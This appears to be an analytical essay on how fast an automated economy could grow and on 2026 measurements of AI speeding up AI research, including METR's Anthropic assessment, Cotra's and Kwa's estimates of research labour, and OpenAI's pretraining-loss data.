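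Binder doesn't expect much faster doublings without a very different technology. A solar panel must be thick enough to absorb light, and a wire thick enough to carry its current. Chemistry also sets a minimum energy for making each kilogram of material, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum.

Living things reproduce much faster. The fastest microalgae double every couple of hours, and fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days, though Epoch AI calls the comparison with fruit flies weak evidence. A comment on *The Industrial Explosion* proposes breeding small organisms in huge numbers and merging them into large biological robots, which would build ordinary factories. But algae can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances, so Binder doubts that anything like them could power an economy. Binder can't rule out doubling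 times of several days for advanced nanotechnology that worked entirely on the spot and needed no power lines.

His estimate covers only energy. Robots and chips have longer supply chains, and he finds it harder to work out from physics how fast their production could double.

A thousandfold expansion takes ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024. The table shows how long that would take at different speeds.

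| | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 3% a year | 23 years | About 230 years |
| Today's methods and economy, with half of output reinvested | 4.3 years, then 2.3 years, then 20 months each | About 20 years |
| Today's methods in an economy already rebuilt for growth, with everything reinvested | 1.2 years | 12 years |
| Binder's fast-reproducing solar power, counting only energy | 10 days to a month | 100 days to 10 months |

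In the 20-year case, the first two doublings take a third of the time and make the economy only four times as large. The last three take five years and expand it from 128 to 1,024 times its original size.

Land might run out before the tenth doubling. Covering all of it with Binder's panels would provide about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times what humanity uses now and enough for slightly more than eight doublings. Forethought's 3,000-fold increase is based on far more sunlight than panels on land could turn into electricity. Further growth would need panels at sea or in space, another source of energy, or more output from each joule.

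### What could hold up construction

The 20-year figure assumes that new equipment becomes useful after half a year, which seems optimistic for much of the world. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) found that similar projects usually take two years or more outside China, though converting an existing car plant can take six to ten months.

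Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The scarcest parts are the precision gears in the joints, and current production is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, even with people still running the factories. One precedent for such rapid growth is US production of fighter planes, which had been growing 25% a year before the Second World War and then nearly tripled each year. Binder's model has about 20 million robots in use four years after full automation, which looks achievable given these figures.

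Chip factories may be a harder problem. A commenter on Binder's first essay expected them to be the main bottleneck, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the equipment the economy needs, though he hadn't studied them in detail. Even with a small share, chips could still be a bottleneck, because spending more on them may not make production grow faster.

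The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives one reason why money may not be enough. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra discuss when AI and its machines could keep growing in number if every human died. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because textbooks leave out so much of what the workers know. Cotra answers that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, since AI chips are scarce. More capable AI could also learn by trial and error.

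Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to survive without people within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. They disagree partly about what today's robots lack. Cotra suspects they mainly lack intelligence, which better AI would supply. Lee thinks they also need much better hands and must break down less often. He mentions a sidewalk delivery robot that seemed to work very well six years earlier but still isn't in use everywhere.

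Raw materials look less likely to stop growth. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large increase in its cost would have little effect. Copper is one of the harder cases. The average ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% now, and an economy ten times as large might have to use ore with 0.15%. Below about 0.1%, extraction could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. Oil would run short much sooner, since building a fourfold larger economy would use up most of what remains. Binder estimates that if solar and nuclear power had to replace fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

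Some experiments take a fixed amount of time. Binder's batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. A full test would take a year, during which an energy supply that doubled every 16 days would double about 23 times. Engineers could try to age samples faster, or start building before the test ends and replace whatever fails. Otherwise, the testing has to come before the rapid growth. Delays like this also make the highest answers to Cotra's question harder to believe.

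### Economists' objections

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1% to US output over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate in effect assumes AI will stay as capable as it was in 2023. He thinks economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen. They may be right, but he considers whether it will happen a question about technology rather than economics.

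The historical record gives both sides some support. For much of history, a larger economy supported more people, who had more ideas, and growth sped up. Open Philanthropy recounts that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the trend in world population and, apparently as a joke, predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has fallen since. Robots could restore the old link between output and the number of workers. But the failed forecast shows that accelerating growth can end well before resources run out.

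Another objection is that services people want from other people, such as childcare, will become more expensive compared with manufactured goods, and could then make up so much of the economy that its measured growth stays low. Binder accepts that their prices will rise, but he is predicting physical output, which could grow enormously even if economists are right that GDP growth will stay low. Epoch AI also warns that economic output can be a poor guide here, and notes that its measured growth could even fall during full automation.

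Economists also point out that new ideas are getting harder to find. This matters a great deal for Cotra's measure but not for Binder's basic estimate, which assumes no research.

Growth might still stall on tasks that only people can do. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers. This is the same limit as in Amdahl's law. This calculation works only if people can move to wherever the work is, but Lee points out that a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. He thinks an AI-run economy would need tens of millions of people for such jobs.

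It is also unclear who would want so much output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production. Ordinary demand could therefore support the first three or four doublings, but perhaps not the other six. Commenters on his first essay suggested that arms races could keep growth going after that, since there is no limit to how much rivals can spend on weapons. One of them replied that an arms race is a special scenario rather than the normal course of an economy.

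Governments could also refuse to allow an industrial explosion. Binder expects regulation to slow one but not to stop it, because any country that allowed it would soon be far richer and better armed than the rest. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. This is a good argument against expecting a ban in one country to last, but it doesn't show how long governments could delay construction if most of them were cautious. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion is possible but did very little to show how likely it is. That seems fair, since Binder calculates how fast an automated economy could grow if its owners wanted it to, and he starts from the point where AI can already do the physical work.

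## What measurements inside AI companies show in 2026

AI can't yet do the physical work that Binder's calculations start from, but by late 2026 it was doing much of the routine work of AI research. Outsiders could therefore begin to measure the strength of the feedback loop. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and OpenAI published a record of its own progress going back to GPT-3.5. These are the most direct data so far on whether AI speeds up AI research, but they are incomplete because the companies decide what outsiders may publish.

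### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

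The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The newer trend is about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), which implies that the earlier trend was about 15.

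Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

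METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. This guess is much less certain than the measured change in the scores. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one preferred an explanation that the public version redacts to "non-AI factor".

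Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers, so readers can't check the 80%. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future for criticizing the redactions.

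Even so, a doubling in a year is hard to reconcile with the view that AI would barely speed up AI research. It is consistent with both a gradual and a compressed takeoff, and Naam could still be right that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. We can learn very little from it about a sudden rise, because Yudkowsky expects the decisive change to come after a threshold that AI may not have reached. METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

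### Other explanations for the faster pace

A single large jump could produce a similar curve. In spring 2026, Anthropic's new and more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored nearly six points above the company's old trend line. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only about one point above that line. With so few models, the estimate also depends heavily on where the faster trend begins. When Anthropic fitted its own scores that spring, growth was 1.9 times as fast if the new trend started at Opus 4.5 and 4.3 times as fast if it started one model later, at Opus 4.6.

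Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a jump at Mythos and no other change. He thinks the unreleased models that METR included rule out that interpretation. But when dprkay redrew METR's graph, a jump followed by growth 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast as before also fit well. If that is what happened, Anthropic has still sped up, but the part of last year's gain that came from the jump won't recur.

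The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 and finds that the best score on its index rose 90% faster afterward. Anthropic's models did not show a similar speedup until late 2025. If each company sped up only once, and by about the same factor, Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year or more later.

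This explanation needs only one cause for both accelerations. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's. METR allows that something other than AI helped to start Anthropic's, but thinks AI is now the main reason it continues. However, OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 seems to have lasted for some time without much help from AI, which makes it harder to assume that AI is mainly what sustains Anthropic's. METR may have seen evidence against the single-cause explanation, but the public can't tell. A second acceleration at either company would be strong evidence against it.

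AECI also covers only well-specified tasks with checkable answers. If a company tuned its models more and more towards such tasks, their scores would accelerate even if their usefulness did not. A constant amount of this tuning would raise every score without making the trend steeper. The benchmarks are also running out of difficult questions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who test public models for METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Lambert and Narayanan expect the hardest parts of research to be those that nobody can specify well, so METR's main figure can't refute their view.

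### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has seen only the public version. Her calculation has three steps, each with its own assumption:

1. **Software is only part of progress.** Capabilities also depend on training compute, which did not start growing faster. Software must therefore be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times.
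2. **Researchers are only part of software progress.** They also need chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and chips matter about equally, and that the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, she widens the range for software to 2 to 3 times, and squaring this gives 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. **Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.** After several months at the new pace, the remaining improvements take more work. She therefore raises her estimate to about 10.

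Cotra uses "tenfold labour" to mean that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

The squaring makes the answer very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to several speeds, assuming that software and computing power previously contributed equally to progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

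| Overall progress compared with before | Software progress needed | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times as much |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, the labour required would fall from 9 times as much to about 7. It would also fall if software contributed more than half of earlier progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. If software had supplied three-quarters of progress, it would need to improve only 2.3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, which would take about 5.4 times as much labour.

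The second step uses the σ = 1 case from the growth model, where labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If σ were 0.5 with the same equal weights, extra labour could at most double the pace, so software progress could not reach 2.5 to 3 times the old pace without more chips for experiments. So if METR is right about AI's role, a shortage of chips is probably not yet the main limit on research, although many sceptics expected it to be.

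Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is close to the benefit of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. METR gave these polls little weight because the staff had not thought much about their answers. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The agreement between 10 and 12 may therefore be partly luck.

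Cotra's third step matters most for what happens next. Suppose software efficiency used to double once a year, and each doubling requires a doubling of research labour (an *r* of 1). If the pace triples, labour has to double three times a year. Hiring supplies one of those doublings, so AI's contribution would have to grow fourfold every year to keep the pace steady. If AI did cause most of the acceleration, the feedback loop could therefore be strengthening rapidly even while METR's graph shows a straight line.

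Cotra writes in the essay's subtitle that a "naive extrapolation" of compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if AI's contribution grows faster than the research gets harder. One year of faster progress can't show whether it does, because a loop with *r* slightly below 1 looks much the same at first as one with *r* slightly above 1. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

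### Code written and tasks finished

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had estimated the effect on researchers in a different way in July. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that AI helps only with that half, and that code and other work matter equally. Research output then rises with the square root of the amount of code:

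8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times.

The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, extra code soon loses its value, so researchers would have written eight times as much code only if AI had made coding far faster, at least 23 times as fast in Kwa's example. That would leave them a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers would spend nearly all day coding, so a smaller gain in coding speed would explain the same eightfold increase.

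Counting lines overstates the gain because AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same job. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Adjusting by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the gain to researchers falls to about 2.1. People also write code of little value once writing it becomes easy. Kwa settled on about 2.5 and thought a figure below 2 unlikely, though others at METR disagreed. He says Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

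Applying Cotra's first two steps to Kwa's figure of 2.5 gives a speedup of about 1.6 times for software progress and about 1.3 times for overall progress, the bottom of the range METR considers plausible. The two estimates cover different months, and Kwa's leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. Both could be right if AI's benefit grew about fourfold between spring and October. That would be extraordinarily fast, so it seems at least as likely that Kwa's figure is too low, Cotra's is too high, or both.

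The companies' other figures show where AI does the work:

| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its code that Claude writes | Over 80% |
| OpenAI | Agent running time for each human workday in research | 3.1 workdays |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish without help | 46% |
| OpenAI | Checks on training runs that agents complete | 79% |
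| OpenAI | Complex programming tasks for running models that agents fail | 75% |

The first figure comes from gentic.news. Popular AI (2026) warns in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the second figure measures only how long agents run, so it doesn't mean that research goes three times as fast. The last three figures come from *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which also reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. At that price, a shortage of chips could limit how much more the agents can help, even if they get better.

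If all research consisted of such tasks and agents finished their 46% instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%, so by Amdahl's law research could go at most 1.9 times as fast. A tenfold gain in labour therefore requires AI to help a great deal with tasks it can't finish alone, or to do much better at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

People still choose the direction of research. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remains much weaker at judging which goals to pursue. Narayanan predicted roughly this division of labour, and it also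 fits the AI Futures Project's model, in which automated coding comes before good research taste. Narayanan and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether AI will soon acquire that judgement, and measurements from 2026 alone can't settle this.

### What OpenAI's pretraining loss adds

Benchmark scores reflect both what a model has learned and how well its developers have trained it to use that knowledge. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for tracking a simpler measure, pretraining loss. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text to predict the next token, or piece of text. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen after this first stage, before developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems.

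Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the correct one. Then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

Some writers call this log-perplexity. A loss of 0.91 means the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of e^−0.91, or 40%. OpenAI measured the losses in the table on code from its own projects, and overfeed.news reported them in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

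| Model or level | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

These differences add up over many tokens. Over a 100-token passage, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct text about three million times as probable.

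*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, since each further reduction in loss usually takes a larger increase in computing power than the last.

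A factor of seven makes 2026 look more unusual than it was, because the earlier trend was so flat. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, mostly through reasoning and other post-training.

The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. If that is the main explanation, OpenAI was using up an overhang of ideas and chips, and the fast decline in loss should end once it has caught up. This seems at least as plausible as an acceleration caused by AI, and the loss data alone aren't enough to distinguish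 the two.

The measurements may be faulty too. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text, and it isn't clear whether the figures are adjusted for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the acceleration.

Lower loss doesn't translate directly into capability either. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among downloadable reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as they did for the best downloadable reasoning models overall. So an AI company could make considerable progress even if its pretraining stopped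 improving.

Loss fell sharply in 2026, but two broad capability indices show no matching break in their trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until someone tests this, the sevenfold figure is poor evidence that AI as a whole is improving much faster.

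Loss also can't show whether abilities will arrive suddenly. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. As loss falls smoothly, AI's abilities could rise gradually or jump at a threshold such as the one he expects.

Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress is more directly relevant to the feedback loop. He reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders usually overestimate the number. This supports the view that software could keep improving without ever larger training runs. It may also put software closer to its ceiling than Forethought's figure of 10^29 operations implied. But Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

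### How forecasts moved

Several people who study AI research for a living had expected a much smaller effect. Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work four times as fast. The essay's title says such a gain would "radically" shorten its author's timelines. Cotra's estimate for October is more than twice that fourfold gain.

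Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met if overall progress doubles and AI automation of the research is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

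The AI Futures Project had judged that events were running at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding puts Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario, and Cotra thinks it points to shorter timelines than the project's forecasters gave. In the project's 2025 forecast, software research goes five times as fast once AI can do all the coding. Cotra estimates that it was already going 2.5 to 3 times as fast in October 2026, five months before the forecast date for that milestone. But the forecast's largest accelerations come later, when AI also chooses the experiments, and no company has reported that yet.

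Others have reached similar dates from different evidence. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on its own research and projected that Claude would lead that research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Patel expects AI research to follow the path that mathematics took in 2026. Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports very different answers from a broader group. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

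The panel answered before the Navier–Stokes proof, METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss data, so its dates don't show how the members would weigh that evidence. The panel was also asked about a milestone that is harder to reach than the one the company data are relevant to. If people stayed ahead in even one occupation, the institute's milestone would be delayed, even if AI had been doing all of AI research for years.
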